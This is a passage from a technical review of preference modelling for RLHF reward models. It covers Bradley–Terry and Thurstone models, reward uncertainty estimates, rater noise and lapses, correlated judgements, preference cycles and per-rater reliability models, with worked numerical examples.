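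Noisier raters therefore produce smaller reward gaps. Suppose two groups perceive the same difference in quality, but one picks the better answer 88.1% of the time and the other 73.1%. The fitted gap is 2 points for the first group and 1 point for the second. If τ is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the ideal system gives the better one 88.1% of the time after training on the first group's choices and 73.1% after training on the second's. It reproduces the raters' mistakes as if they were part of the preference. Halving τ for the second group would raise that figure to 88.1%, but the developer would have to know that the smaller gap came from noise.

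### Putting the uncertainty back

A standard reward model is a single best fit, so it gives each answer one score with no measure of uncertainty like TrueSkill's σ. A score based on thousands of similar comparisons therefore looks the same as a guess about an unfamiliar kind of text. This makes it hard to decide which comparison to ask for next. It also makes high scores risky to act on, because a search for the highest-scoring answer tends to find answers with overestimated scores.

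TrueSkill's prior also kept scores finite. Without it, if each answer had its own free score, the best fit would put an answer that won its only comparison infinitely far ahead. With the prior, such a winner's score rose by 4.2 points. In a reward model, shared weights and penalties on extreme values have to keep scores finite.

A Gaussian process is the most direct extension of TrueSkill. It gives every possible answer's score a bell curve and correlates the scores of similar answers. In the earlier example, A beats B and A's mean rises from 25 to 29.2. Suppose nobody has compared a third answer with anything, but its score has a correlation of 0.9 with A's and none with B's. Its mean still rises to 28.8, and its standard deviation falls from 8.33 to 7.42. An answer unrelated to both stays at 25 with a standard deviation of 8.33. The drawback is that the time for exact calculations grows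 with the cube of the number of answers.

The Laplace approximation starts from the best-fitting weights. It measures how sharply the posterior falls as the weights move away from those values, and replaces the posterior with a bell curve of the same curvature. Doing this for a whole language model takes too much computation, so researchers often apply it only to the final layer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it to a final layer of about 512 weights and uses the resulting uncertainty to help choose which comparisons to request. An answer's score gets a wide error band if its features differ from those of other answers in ways that the compared pairs rarely did.

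Researchers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The 2017 researchers trained each model on a random resample of the data and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. The method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

The free constant can also distort an ensemble's uncertainty estimates. Two members can agree on every difference between answers while their rewards for each answer differ by four points. Each answer then has a standard deviation of 2.8, so the ensemble looks very uncertain even though its members rate the answers identically relative to one another. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero and notes that people often overlook this step.

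### What recent uncertainty methods have gained

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: ensembles of small networks on top of a fixed language model, ensembles of lightly retrained language models, random deletion of features at prediction time, and a Laplace approximation on the final layer. It trains them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and scores them by how often they are confidently right or confidently wrong. The Laplace method did best in most settings but did worse than the small-network ensemble on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that left the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, but most earlier work had started from generic language models.

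All four methods were about equally well calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. The researchers didn't use the uncertainties to train a chatbot, so the comparison can't show which method leads to better answers.

Some evidence on that comes from best-of-N sampling, a simpler use of reward models in which the system writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Bayesian reward models reduced the exploitation of scoring errors in this setting. Its own method infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples given at the time of use, so a user can steer the scores without retraining. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

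How large should the subtraction be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer by imagining an adversary who may shift the belief about a reward towards lower values but pays τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence for doing so. If the belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the worst case is

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2τ)

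With τ = 1, an answer with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.5 has an effective reward of 1.375, which is lower than the 1.875 for an answer with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The general version of the formula approaches the ensemble's average reward when τ is very large and its lowest reward when τ is very small. People had already been using both of these rules.

The minus sign comes from assuming that the system will exploit errors, so the derivation doesn't prove that caution is correct. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2τ), which makes uncertainty a bonus. The cautious formula also needs a good estimate of σ², and with five ensemble members the typical error in that estimate is about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well the formula works with estimates this rough.

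These methods mostly describe uncertainty about the weights. More comparisons reduce this uncertainty, but no amount of data removes the raters' own noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models the two separately, with one random variable for the ambiguity of preferences and another for the final weights. Both estimates depend on the form of the model, so if that form is wrong, the reward model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

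### Why a tournament model works when nobody plays twice

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) asked why Bradley-Terry models should work for reward modelling. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They contrasted reward modelling with chatbot leaderboards, where raters compare whole systems. One leaderboard had 130 systems and 1.7 million comparisons, so each system appeared in over 26,000 of them on average. A reward-modelling dataset of N answers often has only N/2 comparisons, with each answer appearing in just one.

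Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 80,000 answers, that is roughly 900,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, but the dataset would contain only 40,000. More seriously, the pairs aren't connected. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, no chain of results links A to C.

A reward model can estimate a new answer's score from features of its text, much as a sports analyst can estimate a new team's strength from its players and budget. Sun and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, a neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true reward up to an added constant. They assume that the raters follow Bradley–Terry, that the true reward changes smoothly with the features, that few comparisons are very lopsided, and that training gets close to the best possible fit.

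This result is reassuring about the limit of infinite data, but we can learn little from it about any real dataset. The main term of the theorem's error bound shrinks as n^(−a/(a + d)), where d is the number of features and a depends on the smoothness of the reward and the rarity of lopsided pairs. With a = 4 and d = 4,096, a million times more data would shrink that term by about 1%. Reward models learn faster than this in practice, presumably because the reward depends on far fewer than 4,096 independent features, but the theorem doesn't explain the faster learning.

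The proof also gives a reason to prefer close comparisons. A small error in a win probability p produces an error in reward that is roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large, so the same error in p distorts the reward about 13 times as much at a 98% win rate as at 50%.

### The case that order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need Bradley–Terry. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters. Doubling the rewards, cubing them or applying any other increasing function leaves the chosen answer unchanged. So a reward model could give poor win probabilities and still pick the best answer, provided it ranked the answers correctly.

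The formal guarantee for this approach is weak. It uses the rate at which a model agrees with the raters' choices to set a lower bound on the share of pairs the model orders correctly. This bound exceeds 50% only when agreement exceeds 98.4%, and no model can agree with new judgements that often if the raters are wrong 5% of the time. A simpler argument covers noisy raters. If they pick the better answer more than half the time for every pair, a model that perfectly predicts their majority choice will order every pair correctly.

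As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, the researchers train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing the classifier the opponent. They use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. This resembles the win rates that TrueSkill replaced in translation, but ignoring the opponent is safer here because both answers to a prompt come from the same system. Every answer to that prompt is therefore compared against the same range of opponents.

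More than 12,000 runs compared the two approaches, using six language models and two datasets of helpful and harmless answers. An existing reward model stood in for the raters, with error rates from 5% to 38% and more mistakes on pairs of answers with similar scores. Each newly trained model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the original reward model scored the choice. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, the classifiers usually did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased. At a fixed, moderate error rate, they also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

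Real raters often disagree more than 10% of the time, so this is a serious challenge to the default method. But the Bradley–Terry model itself may not be the cause. The simulated raters followed a logistic curve, so the model had the right form for the noise, and its worse results must come from how the networks learn from limited data. Real raters may make errors that don't follow this curve, and the experiment can't show which approach would work better in that case.

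Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers from the same system to one prompt are often so similar in quality that they are hard to tell apart, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more. Training on these mixed pairs led to better choices, with the largest gains when the answers to each prompt were most alike. Such comparisons would also fix the separate constants relative to one another. But the simulated rater scored every answer on one scale, which a person may not have when asked whether an answer about taxes is better than a poem.

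### When order is not enough

Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings such as best-of-N sampling and contextual bandits, where a system makes one choice per prompt and collects its reward. The standard RLHF objective adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the distances between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equally often, and τ = 1.

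| Rewards | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |

Both sets of rewards put the answers in the same order, but training on them produces different systems. A developer can compensate for a change of unit by adjusting τ, but no value of τ undoes a change in the relative gaps between rewards.

Distances also matter when rewards add up over time. Suppose one clip earns 0 and then 3, and another earns 2 and then 2. The second has the higher total, 4 to 3. Squaring each reward keeps the individual steps in the same order but gives the first clip the higher total, 9 to 8. In the 2017 experiments, the size of the reward mattered for the robotics tasks, while on Atari the researchers could reduce the true rewards largely to their signs.

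Choices under uncertainty also depend on the size of the rewards, not just their order. If one option guarantees the middle answer and the other gives an even chance of the best or the worst, the two have the same expected reward when the answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, but the gamble has a higher expected reward when they are worth 0, 1 and 4.

Comparisons reveal distances between scores only through win rates, which the model converts to distances using the assumed noise curve. On the scale used earlier, where the two curves have the same slope at zero, a 99% win rate means a gap of 4.6 points under Bradley–Terry and 3.7 under Thurstone. A developer who needs the distances therefore needs to know whether the noise curve is right.

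## Testing whether rater noise is independent and Gaussian

Thurstone's Case V assumes that each item has a single score and that the noise around it is Gaussian, independent and equal in variance. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and each failure distorts the scores differently, so each assumption needs a separate test.

### How hard one surprising label pulls

Suppose answer A leads answer B by d noise units, where one unit is √2 η, as in the Case V formula, but a rater picks B. That label becomes less likely as d grows, so fitting it lowers the estimated gap. The strength of this effect is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to d, which depends on the assumed noise.

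- Gaussian noise: B wins with probability Φ(−d), so the pull is φ(d)/Φ(−d). At d = 3 this is 0.00443/0.00135 = 3.28.
- Logistic noise: B wins with probability logistic(−1.702 d), where the factor 1.702 keeps the two curves within one percentage point of each other everywhere. The pull is 1.702 × logistic(1.702 d), which is 1.69 at d = 3.
- Gaussian noise with lapses: the rater answers at random with probability λ, the lapse rate, and half of those random answers go to B. B therefore wins with probability (1 − λ)Φ(−d) + λ/2, and the pull is (1 − λ)φ(d) divided by that probability. With λ = 10% and d = 3, it is 0.00399/0.0512 = 0.08.

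| A's lead in noise units | Gaussian | Logistic | Gaussian, 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 1.69 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 1.70 | 0.002 |

The Gaussian pull keeps growing with the lead, because only a smaller gap can explain the upset in that model. The logistic pull levels off at 1.70. With lapses, the pull peaks at a lead of a little over one unit and then fades, because a careless click becomes the more likely explanation.

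Careless clicks therefore do the most damage to a Gaussian model, mainly by shrinking its estimates of the largest gaps. If raters lapse 10% of the time, an answer that leads by three units wins 94.9% of its comparisons. A Gaussian model without lapses estimates that lead as 1.63, and a true lead of 1 as 0.87. The large gap shrinks by almost half and the small one by an eighth, so adjusting τ can't correct both. More labels from the same raters make these estimates more precise but don't remove the bias.

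Adding a lapse rate fixes this if the rate is right, but then the vote of the one rater who picks B has almost no effect, even though that rater may be the only one who noticed an invented citation in A. The lapse rate is also hard to learn from a single pair, because a 94.9% win rate fits a lead of 3 with 10% lapses and a lead of 1.63 with none equally well. It can be estimated from pairs with an obvious winner. Raters should get these wrong only when they lapse, so their error rate on these pairs is about half the lapse rate.

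Christiano and colleagues (2017), who trained systems on human comparisons of video clips, assumed a lapse rate of 10%. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) fitted lapse rates to four language models acting as judges and got values from 0 to 7%. Human raters get tired and bored, so their rate could easily be higher.

### Telling the curves apart

Win rates for obvious pairs also help to distinguish the Gaussian curve from the logistic one, but only with many comparisons. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. In 2,000 comparisons of A with C, C should win about 6 times under Bradley–Terry's logistic curve, about once under Thurstone's Gaussian curve, and about 20 times under Thurstone's curve with a lapse rate of only 2%. Testing lopsided pairs will therefore detect even rare lapses with far fewer comparisons than it takes to tell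 the two curves apart.

Close pairs are worse for distinguishing Bradley–Terry from Thurstone. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C 85.7% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 86.5% under Thurstone. Even if we knew the first two win rates exactly, we would need about 7,000 comparisons of A with C for that difference to reach two standard errors.

A developer can also estimate the curve from the data with an isotonic model, which requires only that the win rate never falls as the score gap grows. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) compares such a model with the standard one on synthetic data. For a finite set of items, though, different curves can fit the same win rates equally well, even with unlimited data. For most purposes it is enough to sort held-out pairs by predicted win rate and check whether the observed rates match,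 especially where the predicted rates are highest.

### A thousand judgements from twenty people

Suppose 20 raters each compare a plain answer with a tailored one on 50 different prompts, and 60% of the 1,000 judgements favour the tailored answer. A rater who likes tailored answers on one prompt probably likes them on the next, so judgements by the same rater are correlated. Assume the correlation is 0.1.

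If each judgement has variance v, the sum of m judgements by one rater has variance

m v + m(m − 1)ρ v = m v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Independent judgements would give m v. Survey statisticians call the extra factor the design effect, and here it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 judgements carry about as much information as 1,000/5.9, or 169, independent ones.

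A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to raters whose personal rates of choosing the tailored answer have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points around the average of 60%. That spread seems modest for a matter of taste.

A model that assumes independence gets the average right here but badly understates the uncertainty. Under Bradley–Terry with a flat prior, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. The model's posterior standard deviation is 0.06, but it should be 0.16. The model therefore puts the probability that the plain answer is more popular below one in a billion, when it should be about one in 200. Methods that subtract a multiple of the posterior variance from an uncertain reward would subtract an amount 5.9 times too small.

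Extra judgements from the same raters add little information. As m grows, the effective number of judgements approaches the number of raters divided by ρ, so judgements from these twenty raters can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent ones. Spreading the same 1,000 judgements over 200 raters, five each, would make them equivalent to 714 independent ones.

Independence is simple to test if the data include rater identifiers. If judgements were independent, each rater's count of tailored choices would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 around the expected 30. If judgements by the same rater had a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation would be 8.4. The ratio of the observed variance to the variance expected under independence estimates the design effect.

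A related check doesn't need rater identifiers. It tests whether results for each pair vary more than the fitted model allows. Bakshi and colleagues did this for votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In the data up to August 2024, the variance was 1.71 times what independent votes would give, and in a smaller release from 2025 it was 1.13 times. These figures reflect any misfit of the model as well as correlation between votes.

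Judgements can also depend on each other within a single prompt. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers made all six comparisons among four images, and the released data contain no loops in which one designer preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Independent noise would have produced many. A rater with fresh noise in each comparison would form a loop 13% of the time among three items spaced one Bradley–Terry point apart. Perhaps the designers settled on a ranking and followed it, or the collection process removed the loops. Either way, a model that treats the six comparisons as independent draws overstates how much information they contain.

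### Why similar answers are easier to compare

Case V is the most restrictive version of Thurstone's law. In the complete version, each item has its own spread σ_i, and the impressions of two items can be correlated:

P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρ_ij σ_i σ_j))

Case I of Thurstone's law of comparative judgment applies to one observer who judges repeatedly, and Case II extends the law to a group. Case III sets the correlations to zero, Case IV also treats the spreads as nearly equal, and Case V treats them as exactly equal.

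Unequal spreads alone can make a higher-scoring answer do worse than a lower-scoring one against the same opponent. Suppose A is an ambiguous answer with score 2 and spread 3, and B and C are clear answers with scores 1 and 0 and a spread of 1 each. A beats B 62.4% of the time, but A beats C only 73.6% of the time, while B beats C 76.0% of the time. Case V cannot represent this, and fitting it to the A–B pair alone would shrink the true gap of 1 to 0.45.

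Positive correlation between a rater's impressions of two answers makes the better answer more likely to win. Two drafts of the same answer share most of their content, so a rater who dislikes the topic or tone dislikes it in both. That reaction cancels in the comparison, leaving only the rater's response to the paragraph where the drafts differ. If the impressions have standard deviations of 1 and the score gap is 0.5, the better draft wins 63.8% of the time when the impressions are uncorrelated and 78.5% when their correlation is 0.8. This is compatible with the finding by Sun and colleagues that answers from one system to one prompt are often hard to tell apart, because they were describing small gaps in quality, whereas correlation reduces the noise around a gap of any size.

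Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. They compared head-to-head results between related systems with the results implied by the systems' scores. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against common opponents implied 60.3%. Overall, votes between versions of one system were as lopsided as Bradley–Terry predicts for a score gap 37% larger than theirs. The gap would have to be 26% larger for different sizes of one generation and 12% larger for other systems from the same lab. If unrelated systems have uncorrelated noise, these increases correspond to correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20.

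Several checks support the result. Unrelated systems that launched within two weeks of each other showed no such effect. The 2025 release showed an effect in the same direction, though it was too small to be convincing for any one type of relation. Related systems also tied more often (44% of votes between versions, against 35% between unrelated systems). This would be expected if noise is correlated and the draw margin is fixed, because less noise leaves more near-equal pairs inside the margin. However, the effect between versions falls from 37% to 21% when the analysis includes ties.

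The cause is less certain than the pattern. Voters who differ in how much they like one lab's house style would produce the same numbers, since house style affects comparisons with other labs' systems but cancels out between systems from the same lab. The pattern matters little for a leaderboard, where correcting for it moved no system by more than three places. It could matter more for reward models, whose training data often contain two answers from the same system. When these pairs are mixed with pairs from different systems, the similar answers from one system would get reward gaps that are too large by comparison. In one set of human judgements of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found same-system pairs 17% more decisive, but the effect was absent when they used only the training portion.

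The comparisons alone can't determine all the spreads and correlations. Ten items have only 45 win rates, while the full model has 45 correlations in addition to the scores and spreads. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding which systems were related before looking at any votes.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If they compare every pair equally often, each item wins half its comparisons. Win totals determine the scores in a Bradley–Terry model, so all three items get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Collecting more data doesn't correct this, even though the raters have clear preferences.

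Uneven sampling makes the result worse. If raters compare A with B ten times as often as the other two pairs, the fitted scores are 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B, an order that comes from the developer's choice of which pairs to show. The model predicts that A beats C 59% of the time, but C actually wins 70% of the time.

Raters can prefer answers in a cycle as a group even when each rater is consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, a Condorcet cycle. A third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

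Two conditions make the idea testable. Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. A WST violation rules out any single score. Under the same premises, strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires i's win rate against k to be at least the larger of the other two win rates. Thurstone's Case V and Bradley–Terry imply both conditions. The ambiguous answer with the wide spread satisfied WST but violated SST, so an SST violation can come from unequal noise around a consistent order.

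Bradley–Terry also requires odds to multiply along a chain, but data can break that rule and still have a clear order. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part. If the linear part gives log-odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, a cyclic part of 0.3 changes them to 1.3, 1.3 and 1.7. The log-odds no longer add along the chain, but A is still best and C still worst. The order breaks down only when the cyclic part exceeds the linear part, so a poor fit makes intransitivity likely but doesn't prove it, according to *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026).

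Most tests start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will usually pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts by assuming that weak stochastic transitivity (WST) is violated. The test measures how far the observed win rates are from the nearest set of rates that would violate WST, and it accepts WST at the 5% level only when that distance exceeds 4.23. By Toyoda's formula, three items with observed win rates of 60% need about 105 comparisons per pair to reach this threshold, and about 420 if the win rates are 55%. A preference dataset with one judgement per pair therefore has far too few comparisons to pass.

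### How often human preferences cycle

Zhu and colleagues counted cycles in the majority votes of five designers over four images, for nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony. For comparison, they drew sets with the same numbers of raters and items from other datasets.

| Data | Sets of four items with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Designers, by criterion | 6–15% |
| Rankings of sushi | 10.7% |
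| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Image preferences (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| Five random raters | 21.1% |

These rates are limited evidence about the population, because small panels create cycles that a larger group wouldn't have. If 60% of all designers prefer A to B, a panel of five still has a majority for B 32% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that rates below 21.1% rule out factions among the designers, which seems too strong. If three designers share a ranking and the other two hold the exact reverse, the majority always matches the three's ranking and never cycles, even though the panel is as divided as it could be.

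A cycle is also more likely to appear when there are more items. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three raters each hold a random ranking, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Real rankings aren't random, and one cycle among thousands of answers may not matter.

Evidence on AI raters is clearer because researchers can have them repeat a comparison as many times as needed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), nearly every combination of language model and dataset violated strong stochastic transitivity (SST) by more than independent noise around one ordering could explain. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rate of three-way cycles in judgements of long answers ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. So a developer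 who replaces human raters with AI judges still has to check for cycles.

### Models that allow cycles, and why one score often predicts as well

One way to represent a cycle is to give each item two numbers, u and v, and set

P(i beats j) = logistic(u_i v_j − u_j v_i)

If every v equals 1, this is Bradley–Terry with u as the score. If the items are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.99, with u and v as coordinates, the formula gives the 70% cycle. Giving each item more numbers allows more complicated patterns. The General Preference Model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) also allows cycles among language-model answers. Its cyclic test data came from ratings on different criteria, for instance preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. Tests on these data show that the model can represent a cycle, but they don't measure how often people produce one.

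Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, make the best case for staying with one score. They rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight of their datasets, including Chatbot Arena, and compared how well different systems predicted the next result. The table gives the average log loss, where lower is better and giving each outcome a 50% chance scores 0.693.

| Dataset | Games per item | Elo | Several numbers per item | Separate win rate per pair |
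|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Tang and colleagues split the loss into the error of the best possible fit and the error added by learning the parameters along the way. Flexible models reduce the first and increase the second, so they need many games per item to do better than simple ones. They do better on Hearthstone, where the choice of deck can plausibly work like rock-paper-scissors. Arena has even more data per system, but Elo still does slightly better there, which suggests that the cyclic part of Arena's votes is small. Bakshi and colleagues also found that allowing cycles barely improved predictions of held-out Arena votes. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) has a plot in which Chatbot Arena looks more cyclic than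 the paper's own platform, but a plot of fitted values is weaker evidence than a test on held-out votes.

RLHF data are far sparser than any of these, so the practical argument for a scalar reward is strong, but it concerns only average prediction. Tang and colleagues prove that, under SST and with unlimited data, Elo recovers the true order if every pair is equally likely to meet, and they give examples where it fails under other pairings. Developers choose which pairs of chatbot answers raters see, so the pairs need not be equally likely.

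Xiao and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions and with at most one label per pair, the reward model gives its highest score to an answer that beats all the others, if there is one. For pairs with several labels, they suggest replacing the votes with the majority choice before fitting. The fit then treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, so this method keeps the winner on top but distorts the distances between scores.

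### What the tests need from the data

Ordinary preference datasets can't support most of these tests. Xiao and colleagues note that each comparison usually has at most one labeller, and Zhu and colleagues note that the public release of ImageReward, a large image dataset, omits rater identities. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says that very few open models come with fully open human data and the method behind it. A developer who wants to test the noise will probably have to collect a pilot set.

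A dataset for testing whether rater noise is independent and Gaussian needs several raters per pair. It also needs all three pairs of each triple, because two pairs can't reveal a cycle. Rater identifiers are needed to measure the correlation within raters and, later, to check whether some raters are less reliable than others. Raters should see some pairs again days later, to separate a person's own inconsistency from disagreement between people. A few pairs should have an obvious winner, to measure lapses.

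If raters tend to pick the left answer, showing A on the left in half the comparisons keeps that habit from favouring A, but the habit still affects the data. If A leads by 2 Bradley–Terry points and being on the left adds 1 point, A wins 95.3% of the time on the left and 73.1% on the right. The average is 84.2%, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.67 points. Recording the position lets the model estimate the habit and recover the full 2 points.

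In one workable design, 100 raters each judge all 30 pairs from ten triples, then judge three of those pairs again a few days later with the sides swapped. That is 33 judgements per rater and 3,300 in total. One hundred raters per pair is enough to detect strong cycles and a lapse rate near 10%, but far too few to tell a Gaussian curve from a logistic one.

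## Inconsistent raters

If a dataset identifies the rater behind each comparison, we can estimate which raters are noisy as well as the overall noise. A model that ignores these identifiers assumes that all raters are equally noisy, which usually distorts the distances between scores before it distorts their order.

### What pooling does to the scores

Suppose answers A, B and C have true scores of 4, 2 and 0. Half the raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the other half choose at random. The raters compare A with C and B with C many times, and a developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the results.

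For B against C, the careful raters pick the better answer 88.1% of the time and the random ones 50%, which averages to 69.0%. The log-odds of 69.0% are 0.80, so the inferred gap is 0.80 instead of the true 2. For A against C, the average is 74.1% and the inferred gap is 1.05 instead of 4. The last two rows of the table show how often an ideal RLHF system would give each answer if the reference model gives all three equally often and τ = 1.

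| | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Inferred score | 0 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Share of answers, true scores | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of answers, inferred scores | 16.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |

The model ranks the answers correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong. A is as far above B as B is above C, yet the model puts A only 0.25 points ahead of B. With these raters, no answer can win more than 75% of its comparisons, so the model would estimate even a very large gap at less than 1.10 points.

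Comparing A with B directly makes the problem harder to see. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps between neighbours are both 0.63. The gaps are now equal, as they should be, but less than a third of their true size. The model predicts win rates of 65.2% for neighbours and 77.9% for A against C, while the actual rates are 69.0% and 74.1%.

A crowd in which everyone guesses half the time would produce the same win rates as a mixed crowd, in which half the raters are reliable and half always guess. The developer can easily tell the two apart using rater identifiers. If each rater judges 20 pairs with an obvious winner, most raters in the first crowd will get about 15 right. In the mixed crowd, half will get nearly all 20 right and the rest about 10, and the developer can recover the full gaps by dropping the raters who guess.

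### One number per rater

Most raters are neither perfect nor random, so it makes sense to estimate how reliable each one is. The simplest way is to multiply the score difference by a reliability β for each rater k:

P(rater k prefers i to j) = logistic(β_k (s_i − s_j))

A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer. AI researchers call a rater modeled this way Boltzmann-rational.

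A rater's reliability, β, determines how much their vote counts. In the earlier toy case, A is either one point better or one point worse than B. A vote for A from a rater with β = 1 raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 73.1%, while the same vote from a rater with β = 0.3 raises it to only 57.4%. Each vote for A adds the rater's β to the log-odds that A is better, and each vote for B subtracts it. One vote for A from the first rater therefore outweighs two votes for B from raters like the second, leaving the probability at 59.9%. When β is negative, the rater tends to choose the worse option, so a vote for B from a rater with β = −0.5 is evidence for A.

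An older model, Crowd-BT, describes unreliable raters differently. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, assume that each comparison has a true result, drawn from Bradley–Terry, and that rater k reports it correctly with probability q_k:

P(rater k prefers i to j) = q_k × logistic(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q_k) × logistic(s_j − s_i)

A perfect rater has q = 1. A spammer, who clicks at random to get paid, has q = 0.5. The formula then gives 50% whatever the scores are, so the spammer's votes don't affect the scores. A rater with q = 0 always reports the opposite, out of malice or because they misunderstood the task, and the model counts each of their votes as a vote for the other option.

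The fitting procedure starts with q = 1 for every rater, which is plain Bradley–Terry, and finds the best scores. It then holds the scores fixed, finds the best q for each rater, and repeats the two steps. To keep the scores finite, Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that has won once and lost once against every real item.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, go back to Thurstone's picture of noisy impressions and give each rater a different amount of noise. The rater perceives an item's score plus a random amount divided by β, so a rater with β = 0.5 has twice the usual noise. Gumbel noise gives the Boltzmann-rational formula above. Gaussian noise gives a version of Case V:

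P(rater k prefers i to j) = Φ(β_k (s_i − s_j) / (√2 η))

An adversary who wants to reverse the ranking perceives a constant minus the true score, which is the same as having a negative β. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to search through combinations of possible adversaries. It takes a small step that improves the scores, recentres them on zero, takes a small step that improves the reliabilities, and repeats. For common kinds of noise, there are no false optima when either the scores or the reliabilities are held fixed, but there can be when both vary. The proof that the method finds the true values assumes that it starts close to them.

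Crowd-BT and the β models make different predictions about obvious pairs. The next table compares two raters who do equally well when the gap is one point.

| True gap | β = 0.5 | Crowd-BT, q = 0.765 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 75.5% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 76.5% |

The first rater struggles to see small differences but rarely misses a large one, while the second sometimes answers without looking. For q above 0.5, Crowd-BT is the same as giving each rater a personal lapse rate of 2(1 − q), or 47% in this example. A real crowd probably contains both kinds of rater, and pairs with an obvious winner are the best way to tell them apart.

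### How BoRaEM fits scores and reliabilities together

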